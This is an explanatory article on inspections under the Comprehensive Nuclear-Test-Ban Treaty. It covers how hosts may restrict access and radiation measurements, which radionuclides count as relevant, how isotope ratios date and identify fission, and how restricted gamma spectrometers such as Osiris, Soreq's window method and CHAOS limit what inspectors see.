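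The negotiators had a recent example to work from, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member state. The two treaties' access rules share some wording. Both let the host shroud "sensitive displays, stores, and equipment" and limit sample analysis to relevant substances. Both also require a host that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to offer an alternative.

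The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules for the inside of buildings. For example, the host may log off computer systems, and it may ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter instead of entering them all. Because the inspectors choose, the host cannot know in advance where it could safely hide something. The Protocol to the test-ban treaty does not mention this kind of random selection, but its list of protective measures only gives examples, so a host could offer it as an alternative.

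A chemical challenge inspection is easier to start than a test-ban inspection. The chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, while the test-ban inspection needs 30 of 51 votes to begin. Tabassi and colleagues call these "red light" and "green light" procedures, respectively. The difference matters most when governments abstain to avoid taking sides, because abstentions can leave a test-ban inspection short of the votes it needs but can't stop a chemical one.

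Once they arrive, chemical inspectors have less time and a smaller area to search than test-ban inspectors. The host must let them inside the perimeter of the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection may then last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The inspectors also monitor vehicles leaving the site, because a host that has broken the treaty could remove its chemicals by lorry. The test-ban Protocol has no such rule. A host could remove cables and drilling equipment, but not an underground cavity.

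No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so we cannot learn from its rules how well managed access works against a reluctant host.

### Access in the inspection report

Article IV of the test-ban treaty requires the inspection report to describe the team's activities and its factual findings. The report must also describe how the host cooperated and give a factual description of how much access it granted, including any alternative means it provided. Inspectors' differing observations may be attached. If the host refused an observer from the requesting state, the report must record that.

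Without a description of access, a finding of "no relevant radionuclides" would be hard to interpret. The team might have sampled the ground above the suspected explosion and found nothing, or it might never have got within a kilometre of that ground. A useful description would say where the team asked to go, what it wanted to do there, why the host objected and what the host offered instead. The treaty does not require this much detail, so a team that wants the Council to understand a dispute has to keep careful notes during the inspection.

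The host sees the team's preliminary findings before the inspectors leave. The two sides must finish reviewing them within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. The host's representative countersigns the findings to acknowledge them, which does not signify agreement. The Director-General later attaches the host's comments to the full report, so a government that closed a site can explain its reasons to every other member state.

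The treaty does not specify what the Council should conclude from a closed site. Refusing access to one building does not by itself prove that a nuclear test took place, and a host with real secrets may have a lawful reason to refuse. But Tabassi and colleagues expect the host's cooperation to play an important role in the Council's examination. A government that offered soil samples and an escorted visit will be in a better position than one that offered nothing, even if both refused access to a similar building.

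The Council may have to wait for this information, because the test-ban treaty sets no deadline for the draft inspection report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must receive the draft within 20 days of the end of a challenge inspection.

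## Which radionuclides count as relevant

Paragraph 89(b) of the Protocol lets a host restrict radiation measurements to determining the "presence or absence" of the types and energies of radiation relevant to the purpose of the inspection. The treaty does not specify those types and energies or name any isotopes. Without an agreed list, a host could claim that almost any peak in a gamma-ray spectrum was irrelevant, and the inspectors could claim that it was relevant.

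### From energies to isotopes

The negotiators wrote about types and energies of radiation, but inspectors need to identify isotopes, and several isotopes can emit gamma rays of nearly the same energy. Cerium-144, a fission product, emits one at 80.1 keV. Iodine-131 emits one at 80.2 keV, xenon-133 and the industrial isotope barium-133 at 81.0 keV, and thorium-231 at 81.2 keV. Thorium-231 is a decay product of uranium-235, so a host that accepted "about 80 keV" as a relevant energy might also reveal its uranium to inspectors. The technical experts have therefore worked from a list of isotopes.

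Kreek, Buckley and Wild's *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections* (1998) describes an early US proposal. The proposal listed seven particulate isotopes, which settle as dust: zirconium-95, niobium-95, barium-140, lanthanum-140, cerium-141, cerium-144 and neodymium-147. It also listed four isotopes of xenon and one of argon. Other countries were working on the same problem. The background papers listed by Sweeney include four talks from a 1998 workshop on restricting what equipment reveals.

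Member states had not yet agreed on the list of relevant radionuclides in May 2011, when the radiation experts at the Baden workshop "highly recommended" further discussion of both the list and measurement restrictions. Faanhof and Kotze (2003), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban-Treaty and the radiological risk to on-site inspection teams*, were therefore premature in describing inspectors' instruments as limited to reporting radionuclides agreed by all the member states.

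The list in use today comes from a January 2012 paper. Working Group B has agreed to restrict gamma-ray measurements to the 17 particulate isotopes on that list, according to the *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* (Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, 2019). *A method for applying measurement restrictions in a HPGe detector* (Aviv, 2017) lists the same 17 and adds four noble gases, for a total of 21.

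The 2012 list has ten more particulate isotopes and one fewer gas than the US proposal. One of the additions is iodine-131, which Kreek and his colleagues had used as an example of an irrelevant isotope that might cause confusion. Iodine, tellurium and caesium are more volatile than zirconium or cerium, so they are more likely to escape through cracks in the rock, which is probably why the experts added them.

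Xenon-135, the gas that disappeared, has a half-life of about nine hours. Inspectors may not start work until nine days after the inspection request, when less than a ten-millionth of it would remain. The CTBTO's permanent monitoring stations still measure xenon-135 because they sample the air continuously. They also use a much longer list of 84 particulate isotopes.

### The 21 isotopes

| Isotope | Half-life | What it contributes |
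|---|---|---|
| Zirconium-95, niobium-95 | 64 days, 35 days | Date the debris over the first several months |
| Molybdenum-99, technetium-99m | 2.7 days, 6 hours | Show very recent fission, but hospitals use them too |
| Ruthenium-103 | 39 days | Shows fission within about the past year |
| Rhodium-106 | 30 seconds | Reveals ruthenium-106, which lasts for years |
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | Escapes easily, but is also a medical isotope |
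| Tellurium-132, iodine-132 | 3.2 days, 2.3 hours | Show fission within the past few weeks |
| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | Points to a reactor |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Survives for decades and gives caesium-134 a comparison |
| Barium-140, lanthanum-140 | 12.8 days, 1.7 days | Show recent fission through strong gamma rays |
| Cerium-141 | 32 days | Helps date debris when compared with cerium-144 |
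| Cerium-144, praseodymium-144 | 285 days, 17 minutes | Remain detectable for several years |
| Neodymium-147 | 11 days | Confirms fission within the past few months |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | Shows that neutrons struck calcium in the ground |
| Xenon-131m | 12 days | Outlasts the other xenon isotopes |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | Shows recent fission even if the solid debris stayed underground |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | Helps tell a bomb from a reactor when compared with xenon-133 |

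The "m" marks a nucleus that stays in an excited state for a while before it releases its extra energy.

Inspectors can look for rhodium-106, even though its half-life is only 30 seconds, because ruthenium-106, with a half-life of about a year, keeps producing it. Ruthenium-106 emits no gamma rays of its own, so a germanium detector can find it only through the rhodium. Cerium-144 likewise replenishes praseodymium-144, and tellurium-132 replenishes iodine-132.

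The gases are on the list because an underground explosion can leave nearly all its solid debris below the surface. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* explains that noble gases are likely to escape even when particles do not. A gas can decay into a solid after it escapes. Xenon-137, for example, has a half-life of about four minutes and becomes caesium-137, so inspectors may find caesium on the ground without any zirconium or cerium.

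The list omits uranium, plutonium and americium, and this omission is the main protection for a host with a weapons plant. The list also omits some fission products, such as antimony-125. Its half-life of nearly three years means it could help with older debris, but Caffrey and colleagues use it as their example of a result the instrument must withhold.

### Why finding a listed isotope is not enough

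According to Kreek and colleagues, reactors produce and release virtually every isotope in the US proposal except argon-37. Reactors also make the ten isotopes the experts added later. An instrument that detected barium-140 would therefore show that fission had happened recently, but not whether it happened in a bomb or a reactor.

The proportions of isotopes can often show whether they came from a bomb or a reactor, because a bomb's fission is over in a tiny fraction of a second, while reactor fuel undergoes fission for months or years. In the reactor, short-lived isotopes reach a level at which they decay as fast as they form, while long-lived ones keep building up.

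Caesium is the clearest example. Both bombs and reactors make caesium-137 directly by fission. Caesium-134 forms mainly when stable caesium-133 absorbs a neutron, and most caesium-133 appears only days after fission, when xenon-133 decays. By then a bomb's neutrons are gone, but a reactor is still producing them. Caffrey and colleagues give the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 activity as essentially zero for a nuclear explosion and 0.50 ± 0.05 for the Chernobyl accident.

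A ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 well above zero is therefore good evidence of a reactor, but a ratio of zero is weaker evidence of a bomb. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so a ratio that starts at 0.50 falls to about 0.02 after ten years. Chernobyl's caesium now has a ratio of a few millionths, which no field instrument could distinguish from zero. Caffrey and colleagues also show a reading of zero from an ordinary fission-product test source. Inspectors who find caesium-137 without caesium-134 need other isotopes to show that the fission was recent.

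The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 can also help to distinguish a reactor from a bomb, though Kreek and colleagues wanted to check for xenon-135 as well. Xenon-135 is no longer on the list.

Detecting argon-37 is stronger evidence of a nuclear explosion than detecting any other single isotope. Aalseth, Day and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection*, explain that it forms when neutrons hit calcium in soil, and that its 35-day half-life gives inspectors enough time to finish their work. But cosmic rays constantly produce a little argon-37 in the ground, so inspectors need to know whether they have found more than the natural amount.

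### How zirconium and niobium date an explosion

Ratios can also show when the fission happened, which lets inspectors check whether debris came from the suspicious event. The niobium-95 that zirconium-95 produces decays in turn into stable molybdenum. An explosion makes very little niobium-95 directly, so almost all the niobium in the debris has built up since then. If there was none at the start, the ratio of niobium activity to zirconium activity after t days is

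R(t) = [λ₂ / (λ₂ − λ₁)] × (1 − e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t))

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay constants of zirconium-95 and niobium-95, each equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. With half-lives of 64.02 and 34.97 days, λ₁ is 0.01083 per day and λ₂ is 0.01982 per day, which gives

R(t) = 2.20 × (1 − e^(−0.00899t))

The ratio is about 0.52 after 30 days and 0.92 after 60.

If seismic stations recorded the event 30 days before the inspectors measure their sample, debris from the event should give about 95 counts in the niobium peak (766 keV) for every 100 in the zirconium peak (757 keV). The detector is almost equally efficient at these two energies, so efficiency and counting time cancel out. Apart from the sample's age, the ratio then depends only on the share of decays that produce each gamma ray, which is about 55 per cent for zirconium and 99 per cent for niobium. If the inspectors instead find 167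 niobium counts for every 100 zirconium counts, the material is about 60 days old and came from something else.

The method works best in the first few months because the ratio levels off, reaching 2.12 after a year and never exceeding 2.20. After 30 days, a 5 per cent error in the ratio changes the estimated age by less than two days. After a year, a reading 5 per cent too low gives an age of about nine months, and a reading 5 per cent too high gives no possible age because it is above the maximum.

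The method also assumes that there was no niobium at the start. In a reactor that has run for a long time, niobium and zirconium activities are nearly equal, so fuel that leaked today would look like debris from an explosion 67 days ago. Kreek and colleagues therefore say the method needs a known or estimated starting mixture. Inspectors would want to check the result against other pairs.

The ratio of cerium-144 to cerium-141 is a useful check because it doubles about every 37 days, and neither groundwater nor a chemical plant will separate two isotopes of the same element. The ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140 is less useful because it has almost levelled off after nine days, when the inspectors may only just be starting.

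This kind of analysis is routine in test-ban monitoring. In December 2025 the CTBTO taught analysts from 14 states about isotope ratios and how to estimate "zero time", the moment of the explosion. Those analysts work with data from the monitoring stations, where paragraph 89(b) does not apply.

### Does "presence or absence" include amounts?

To calculate a ratio, someone or something has to measure two amounts. A host that wanted to reveal as little as possible could argue as follows:

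1. Paragraph 89(b) lets the host restrict radiation measurements to determining presence or absence.
2. An amount, or a ratio of two amounts, is more than presence or absence.
3. The host may therefore insist that inspectors see only a yes or no for each relevant isotope.

This is the strict reading. The inspectors could reply with a purposive reading, which starts from what the restriction is for:

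1. Paragraph 89 protects sensitive places and confidential information that is unrelated to the purpose of the inspection.
2. The purpose of the inspection is to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place.
3. A list of isotopes often cannot settle this, because reactors make the same ones, but their ratios may.
4. The ratios are therefore related to the purpose, and the host may not withhold them.

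The wording favours the host. Paragraph 89 gives the yes-or-no restriction as an example of a legitimate measure, and if inspectors could always demand amounts, the words "presence or absence" would have no effect. The negotiators used the same words in paragraph 89(c) on the analysis of samples, so they probably chose them deliberately. The inspectors can point to paragraph 69(c), which permits them to measure "levels of radioactivity" and to look for anomalies, but paragraph 69 makes all these techniques subject to managed access.

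The strict reading is hard to apply to "absence", however, because no detector can show that a sample contains no barium-140, only that it contains less than some amount. The instrument designed by Caffrey and colleagues reports an isotope only if its peak is at least three times as large as the uncertainty in the background. Counting for longer lowers the smallest amount it can detect, so a host that allowed only a few seconds of counting could make nearly every isotope seem absent. Even on the strict reading, then, inspectors have to know the smallest amount of each isotope that they could have detected.

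The host may have good reasons to withhold amounts, even for isotopes on the agreed list. *Burnup Measurement using Bent Crystal Diffraction Spectrometers for Pebble Bed Reactors* (2025) notes that analysts commonly use caesium-137 to measure burnup, the amount of energy reactor fuel has produced. Low burnup can be a sign that a state ran the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Comparing rhodium-106 with ruthenium-103 may also show whether the fuel was plutonium or uranium, because fission of plutonium-239 makes roughly ten times as much ruthenium-106, which decays into rhodium-106, as fission of uranium-235. The treaty bans nuclear explosions using either metal, so inspectors can establish a violation without knowing which one was used.

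For some experiments, inspectors may need a measurement that the inspected state wants to keep secret. Nuclear-armed states study weapon materials in "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction and which these states consider lawful. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) reports that gamma-ray measurements of the debris and the walls of a test vessel can give insight into the yield of a very small test and how close it came to that threshold, or whether it went beyond it. A weapons laboratory would want to protect this information, but inspectors could not tell a lawful experiment from an unlawful one just by learning that the vessel contained fission products.

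If an instrument reports the activities of all 17 particulate isotopes, anyone can calculate 136 ratios between pairs of them. Only a few are needed to recognise or date an explosion, so states could agree on a short list of permitted ratios, such as caesium-134 to caesium-137 and niobium-95 to zirconium-95. The instrument could also turn each ratio into a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the zirconium age fits the date of the seismic event. This would give inspectors most of what they need without revealing, for example, which metal had undergone fission, but they would have to trust a calculation they could not fully check.

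Designers of inspection instruments have so far sided with the inspectors. Kreek and colleagues wanted activities and ratios as well as identities, and the instrument described by Caffrey and colleagues displays activities in becquerels and the caesium ratio. Aviv's method shows users the parts of the spectrum around the relevant peaks, so they can measure those peaks too. But a laboratory's design choices do not bind a future host. If a host insisted on yes-or-no answers and those left the question open, it would still have to look for an alternative. It would be better to settle the matter in the Operational Manual before an inspection is needed.

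### Old debris, reactor waste and natural potassium

Inspectors may well have to work at an old nuclear test site, since a state that wanted to test again would already have tunnels and equipment there. After 60 years, caesium-137 is the only one of the 17 particulate isotopes likely to remain in measurable amounts, and about a quarter of it is left. A yes-or-no instrument could handle this case quite well, because caesium-137 alone suggests old debris, while caesium-137 with barium-140 and zirconium-95 shows recent fission as well.

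Old caesium-137 in the soil can still distort the caesium ratio. Suppose a recent reactor leak with a ratio of 0.50 lands on soil that already holds ten times as much caesium-137 as the leak adds. The combined ratio is only about 0.05, which is much more like the ratio from a bomb. Inspectors could correct for this by measuring nearby soil that the leak did not reach, but they would need to know the amounts of caesium, not just the ratios.

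Such sites also pose a safety problem. Plutonium dust is dangerous to inhale, but a restricted spectrometer will not report it because plutonium is not on the list. Faanhof and Kotze studied the risk to inspectors of inhaling radioactive particles and raised the possibility of portable equipment to assess their exposure on site. Equipment that identified plutonium would reveal what many hosts want to hide, but a host could instead tell inspectors where to wear masks.

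Waste from a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, is a harder case. It may lawfully contain caesium-137, caesium-134, cerium-144 and rhodium-106, which are all on the list. Chemical processing separates some elements from others, so a ratio such as caesium to cerium may reflect the plant's processing more than the original fission. The two caesium isotopes stay together, but the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 is low if the fuel is old or spent little time in the reactor, as fuel for making weapons plutonium usually does. An innocent host might therefore have to reveal something about its plutonium production to explain why its waste looks a little like bomb debris.

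Hospitals can also cause confusion because doctors use iodine-131 and technetium-99m to treat and examine patients, and either isotope could turn up in sewage far from any reactor. If inspectors found either isotope without other fission products, the most likely source would be medical.

Inspectors also need to be able to detect potassium-40, although it is not on the list. It occurs naturally in almost all soil and rock and emits a gamma ray at 1,461 keV. If a spectrometer finds none of the 17 isotopes, the site may be clean or the detector may be broken. A potassium peak at the right energy shows that the detector is working. The draft equipment list from the 2011 workshop therefore called the reporting or analysis of natural background "essential".

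The instrument described by Caffrey and colleagues displays potassium-40 and two other natural isotopes, lead-214 and thorium-228. Potassium-40 reveals almost nothing about a weapons plant, but thorium-228 might, because it is also a decay product of uranium-232, which contaminates uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. An unusually high reading could suggest that the host stores recycled uranium nearby. Inspectors only need to know that the thorium-228 peak is present and in the right place, so a host could reasonably ask that the instrument hide the peak's size.

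## How a spectrometer can be made to report only relevant radionuclides

A germanium detector also records isotopes that are not among the 17 particulate isotopes on the agreed list, so inspectors need an instrument that sorts them. In 2014 there was no agreement on how to do this reliably, according to *Evaluation of Gamma-Ray Spectroscopy Software for On-Site Inspection*, by Milbrath, Jordan and colleagues. Three years later Aviv, of Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Centre, wrote that there was still no accepted technology for doing so. But American, Israeli and British laboratories have each built a system, and the three restrict the data in different ways.

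### What lead and chemistry can do

Aviv rejected the simplest approach, a shield between the sample and the detector, because no material can absorb only the sensitive gamma rays. A shield absorbs a larger share of low-energy rays than of high-energy ones, and apart from a few jumps at low energies, that share changes smoothly with energy. About 5 millimetres of lead, for example, would cut uranium-235's 186 keV ray to a thousandth of its strength. But it would also cut cerium-141's 145 keV ray, which inspectors want to see, to a few millionths, and let through about two-thirds of the 1,001 keV rays that reveal uranium-238.

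For gases, the equipment chemically separates xenon from the rest of an air sample and then detects gamma rays or X-rays that arrive together with an electron. In *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, Kreek and his colleagues expected the separation to remove anything else a host might want to hide, so xenon measurements need little further restriction. Doing the same with soil would mean dissolving each sample and separating 14 elements from it, and the method would not work for measuring fallout where it lies on the ground. So for solid debris, the instrument has to measure a mixture and restrict the data afterwards.

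### Analyse everything but show only 17 isotopes

Kreek and colleagues preferred to let a computer analyse the whole spectrum and to limit only what it reports. Their laboratory, Lawrence Livermore in California, had already built US customs officers a similar system that displayed and saved the results but not the spectrum.

Osiris, the instrument that Caffrey and his colleagues developed at Idaho National Laboratory, also works this way. *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System-Integration and Field-Testing Report* (Caffrey, Alston and colleagues, 2018) describes the final design. A USB cable connects an 18-kilogram, electrically cooled germanium detector to a rugged notebook computer. The software comes from an instrument that identifies the contents of chemical munitions by their gamma rays. That instrument can hide the spectrum if the user wishes, but Osiris always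 hides it.

The detector can measure a sample in a holder or point down at the ground from a tripod one metre high. On flat ground evenly covered with caesium-137, 57 per cent of the counts in the main peak would come from within 10 metres of the tripod, but 1 per cent would come from more than 214 metres away. An inspector outside a fence could therefore detect a strong source on the other side, so a host may want a filter even for measurements of open ground.

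A hidden spectrum is awkward to calibrate. Normally an analyst measures a test source and recognises its peaks, but here the host's isotopes might appear in the same spectrum, so the analyst may not look. Caffrey, Egger and colleagues (2015), in *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development*, solved this with trial and error. The test source, europium-152, has strong lines at 122 and 1,408 keV and several in between. The software guesses which two of the peaks it has found are those two lines, draws a straight line through them, and checks how many other europium peaks turn up where the line predicts. It keeps the guess with the most matches. One calibration gave

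E = −0.16 + 0.3654x

where x is the number of the bin and E is the energy in keV. A peak centred on bin 1,811 is therefore at 661.6 keV, which points to caesium-137. If the calibration were 0.9 per cent too high, the software would take caesium-137 for iodine-132, whose main line is at 667.7 keV, and the operator would have no spectrum on the screen to raise suspicion.

Once calibrated, Osiris analyses a measurement in five steps:

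1. The software searches the spectrum for peaks.
2. It fits curves to the peaks to find their energies and areas.
3. It looks up each energy in a library of gamma rays and names the isotope.
4. A data filter passes on the results for the 17 relevant isotopes and a few natural ones, and holds back the rest.
5. The screen shows a bar for each isotope, whose height is proportional to the count rate in one of its peaks.

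The software repeats the analysis about every 10 seconds, so inspectors can watch the bars grow. A bar darkens as the detection becomes more certain, and clicking on an isotope shows the energies and areas of its peaks.

For the search, the software moves three neighbouring blocks of bins, each as wide as a peak, along the spectrum and calculates

S = 2M − L − R

where M is the number of counts in the middle block and L and R are the counts in the blocks to its left and right. On a flat background with 100 counts in each block, S is zero. It is also zero on an even slope with 110, 100 and 90 counts. If a peak adds 60 counts to the middle block, S rises to 120. The software also fits a curve at the energies where relevant isotopes should appear, even if the search found nothing there. It can then give an upper limit for an isotope it has not detected.

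Some lines are too close to others to be useful. Rhodium-106's strongest line, at 511.9 keV, almost coincides with the 511.0 keV radiation that appears when positrons meet electrons, so Osiris uses its next-strongest line, at 621.9 keV. But iodine-132 has a line at 621.2 keV, so the software does not identify rhodium-106 when iodine-132 is strong. Inspectors need to know this rule, because an empty bar in that case does not show whether rhodium-106 is present.

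### Three neighbouring peaks in Osiris

The developers of Osiris illustrate the fitting step with caesium-137 at 661.7 keV, iodine-132 at 667.7 keV and antimony-125 at 671.1 keV. The first two isotopes are on the agreed list and antimony-125 is not. Their peaks overlap at the edges, so the software fits all three together:

C(E) = B(E) + h₁g(E − E₁) + h₂g(E − E₂) + h₃g(E − E₃)

Here C is the number of counts at energy E, B is the background, g is a bell-shaped curve, and each peak has its own height h and central energy. The software adjusts the heights and energies until the total curve matches the data as closely as possible. The fit has to include antimony, because otherwise the software could count some of antimony's gamma rays as iodine. The filter withholds the antimony result only after the fit, and the caesium and iodine results go on to the display.

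The filter can withhold antimony only if the lookup has identified it. In one test described by Caffrey and colleagues, Osiris and a human expert analysed the same spectrum from reactor fuel that had cooled for 24 months. The expert found a small peak at 671.5 keV, with 3,173 counts, and identified it as antimony-125. Osiris found 1,660 counts there and attributed them to iodine-132.

The source could not have been iodine-132, because its short-lived parent, tellurium-132, would have decayed away long before. But iodine-132 has a weak line at 671.40 keV, and the library energy for antimony-125 is 671.41 keV, a difference too small for any germanium detector to measure. The program that scored the test matched peaks by energy, so it counted the incorrect iodine-132 label as a correct detection.

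The mistake should not have raised the iodine bar on the display, because that bar depends on the much stronger line at 667.7 keV. An analyst could have avoided the mistake by noticing that this line was missing, or that antimony's line at 427.9 keV was present with about 100,000 counts. Osiris had both pieces of information, so better lookup rules could fix the problem without showing inspectors anything more.

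### Keep only windows around chosen lines

Soreq's method removes data before anyone analyses it. Aviv chose strong gamma lines of the relevant isotopes with little interference from other isotopes, and kept a window around each line from E − ΔE to E + ΔE. The system discards everything outside these windows during the measurement, so inspectors see an ordinary spectrum with gaps.

The 17 isotopes have about 360 gamma lines between them, but the method needs only 23 windows and blocks more than 75 per cent of the spectrum. Soreq's prototype uses a commercial electronics box and saves the remaining data as a text file, which inspectors can convert for use in standard software. In *A method for limiting data acquisition in a high-resolution gamma-ray spectrometer*, Aviv and Lipshtat (2018) found the results practically identical to those from full spectra.

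The width of the windows determines how well they separate the caesium, iodine and antimony peaks. In a detector like the one in Osiris, a peak at this energy is about 1.6 keV wide. An iodine window extending 2 keV either side of 667.7 keV would admit only about 2 per cent of the antimony counts. At 3 keV either side, it would admit about a quarter of them and meet the caesium window, and at 4 keV it would admit about four-fifths.

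Inspectors need some of the background on both sides of a peak to measure its area, so very narrow windows are not practical. The 23 windows could be quite wide. If together they kept a quarter of a spectrum spanning 3,000 keV, they would average about 33 keV each, and inspectors would see the whole antimony peak.

That would leak a little information, but it could also prevent a mistake. An inspector who looked at such a window for the old fuel sample would see a small peak at 671 keV and nothing at 667.7 keV, so she would know that the peak was not iodine.

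Other leaks would matter more to a host. Neodymium-147's strongest line is at 91 keV, where Aviv lists uranium-235 and uranium-238 among the possible interferences, so a window there could reveal uranium. Osiris mainly relies on neodymium's weaker line at 531 keV to avoid interference from X-rays. A window system could also use that line, but inspectors would have to count for longer. Molybdenum-99's second line, at 181 keV, poses a similar problem because it is less than 5 keV from uranium-235's line at 186 keV. Molybdenum-99's strongest line, at 739.5 keV, would be much safer.

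The windows protect the host only if the electronics are stable. If the amplifier's gain changes, every peak moves, and data from a forbidden region can appear in a window. An inspector who could adjust the gain might even move the whole spectrum past the windows in steps and reconstruct it. Aviv proposes putting the electronics out of the user's reach and fixing most of the settings. A pulse generator would also feed in a signal of known size throughout the measurement to reveal any shift.

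Neither design would work as well with a sodium iodide detector, because the caesium, iodine and antimony peaks merge into a single hump. A window around the hump could not separate them, and software would struggle to do so. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory nevertheless says that sodium iodide detectors need information barriers too. An information barrier is hardware and software that analyses sensitive data internally and releases only an agreed result.

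### Which design copes better with an ambiguous peak

*Initial recommendations* objects to windows mainly because one gamma ray is often not enough to identify an isotope. It gives the example of a peak near 80 keV, where all five isotopes below have a line.

| Possible source | Other lines that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| Cerium-144 | 133.5 and 696.5 keV |
| Iodine-131 | 364.5 and 637.0 keV |
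| Xenon-133 | 160.6 keV, but very weak |
| Barium-133 | 302.8 and 355.9 keV |
| Thorium-231, a sign of uranium-235 | 143.8, 163.4 and 185.7 keV |

These are only the best-known candidates. Aviv counted 30 possible interferences with cerium-144's line at 80 keV, but only five with praseodymium-144's line at 2,186 keV.

A window system can handle the simplest case. If inspectors see a peak at 80 keV, they can check the windows at 133.5 keV for cerium and 364.5 keV for iodine. If both are empty, and the count was long enough to show either isotope, the peak probably came from something not on the list of solids. The inspectors cannot tell whether it was barium or uranium, but they do not need to know.

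Mixtures of isotopes are harder to interpret. Cerium-144 emits about 7.4 times as many gamma rays at 133.5 keV as at 80.1 keV, so once the counts are corrected for the detector's efficiency, 1,000 at 133.5 keV should come with about 135 at 80.1 keV. If inspectors find 500 at 80.1 keV, another isotope must have contributed about 365, and the energy windows may not show which one. A computer with the whole spectrum could measure uranium-235's line at 185.7 keV, subtract uranium's share of the 80 keV peak and report only the cerium. The computer would use the host's secret information to improve the result without revealing it to the inspectors.

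For this isotope, both designs can avoid the problem by using the line at 133.5 keV, as Osiris does. But other interferences are harder to foresee. Kreek and colleagues worried that a strong source nearby could mask the low-energy lines, so that the windows would have to move during an inspection. The host would then have to approve new windows in the field.

They also worried about false peaks that arise inside the detector. A high-energy gamma ray can turn into an electron and a positron. The positron soon meets an electron and produces two gamma rays of 511 keV each, and if both escape, the detector records 1,022 keV too little. Thallium-208, present in almost all soil, has a line at 2,614.5 keV and so can produce a false peak at 1,592.5 keV, less than 4 keV from lanthanum-140's strongest line. If a window system has deleted the thallium line, inspectors cannot use it to predict how large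 the false peak should be.

Kreek and colleagues concluded that analysing the whole spectrum was "much more defensible". This is true in the sense that it gives the computer enough information to get the answer right. But inspectors also have to defend the answer before the Executive Council, and Soreq's method lets them show the members a peak that outside analysts can measure, while Osiris lets them show only the software's results.

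One of the 1998 objections has also weakened. Kreek and colleagues knew of no commercial system that could limit a spectrum to fixed windows and prove that nobody had moved them. Soreq has since built a prototype from commercial electronics, though in 2017 Soreq still had to examine data security and test the system in the field.

Windows protect the host's data outside them very well, because the system never stores that data and so nobody can steal it later. Inspectors still see everything inside the windows, including signals from the host's uranium if a window is badly placed.

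### Look for pairs of gamma rays

Some nuclei emit two or more gamma rays at almost the same time, and a British system uses this to identify them. *A Gamma-Gamma coincidence system for radionuclide quantification* (Britton, 2015) describes a laboratory version with two germanium detectors. This version records the energy and time of each gamma ray, and software then searches for pairs that arrived together.

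Iodine-132, for example, emits gamma rays at 667.7 and 772.6 keV in quick succession. If one detector records the first and the other records the second at almost the same moment, the pair is strong evidence of iodine-132. Antimony-125's ray at 671 keV has no partner at 772.6 keV, so requiring both rays excludes it, along with most of the background. Caesium-137 has only one useful gamma ray, so the system has to measure it from each detector's own spectrum.

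The laboratory version stored a list of every event for later sorting. A host would probably object to this list even more than to a stored spectrum, because it also shows which gamma rays arrived together. The field version, called CHAOS, sorts the events inside the electronics as they arrive. In restricted mode it measures only the 17 relevant isotopes and records nothing about any others, according to *CHAOS during an OSI* (Britton, 2019).

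The spectrometer analyses the ordinary spectra and the pairs separately, and each analysis gives its own activities and uncertainties. If the two sets of results agree, inspectors have more reason to trust a result whose spectrum they cannot see. The check is not fully independent, because both analyses use the same detectors and electronics.

CHAOS can show anything from full spectra with fitted peaks to a "traffic light" that shows only whether a relevant isotope is present. The same machine could therefore serve both a host that accepts activities and ratios and one that insists on yes-or-no answers. But a host may trust it less than a machine that cannot show the full spectrum, because someone could change the setting. *CHAOS During an OSI* (Britton and Davies, 2019) describes the system as a prototype, and a host would probably want a way to lock the setting before accepting a finished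 version.

### Ways around the filter

Early versions of Osiris could leak information in several ways, mostly through the hardware. Caffrey and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the first detector had a small computer on top whose screen could display spectra, and that it saved them on a removable memory card. The CTBTO used this model of detector in its 2014 exercise in Jordan. The replacement had no such screen, but it kept the latest spectrum in its memory even with the power off, so someone could have plugged in another computer and copied it.

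The manufacturer, ORTEC, therefore modified the detector to erase its memory whenever someone unplugs the USB cable from the notebook. A host that had checked only the filter software would have missed both problems.

Ordinary analysis software on the notebook is another risk, because an inspector could presumably close Osiris and use it to read the spectrum. Users may need such software to test a new detector, since Osiris reports too few isotopes for some of the tests. In their 2019 validation report, Caffrey and colleagues tell users to remove it before taking the notebook into the field.

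A drawback of erasing the detector's memory when the cable comes out is that an accidental disconnection can destroy a measurement. During a test in Nevada in 2017, a storm tossed the container that sheltered the notebook computer, and the cable pulled the detector over. The detector survived, but if the cable had come out during a count, the spectrum would have been lost, because the notebook saves its own copy only at the end.

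Even the permitted output reveals a little extra information. Osiris writes a summary file that inspectors can read at any time. An example file in the 2018 report by Caffrey and colleagues lists the detector's dead time, the share of the time when it could not record a gamma ray because it was still processing another. A high dead time indicates a lot of radiation, even if all 17 bars are empty.

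The file also gives the smallest activity that Osiris could have detected with each line. This limit depends on the background under the peak, so an analyst could use the limits to reconstruct a rough outline of the hidden spectrum. The outline would be too coarse to show how enriched a host's uranium is, but it might show that a strong source was nearby. Rounding the limits would reveal less about the spectrum while still letting inspectors judge roughly how sensitive the measurement was.

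### Erase the spectrum or encrypt it

Kreek and colleagues wanted the instrument to keep no raw data. It would start from a read-only disc and have nowhere to save a file. The user would be unable to exit the analysis program, which would erase the spectrum from its memory when it finished. Only a printed report would remain, with a code calculated from its contents so that inspectors could later show that nobody had altered the report.

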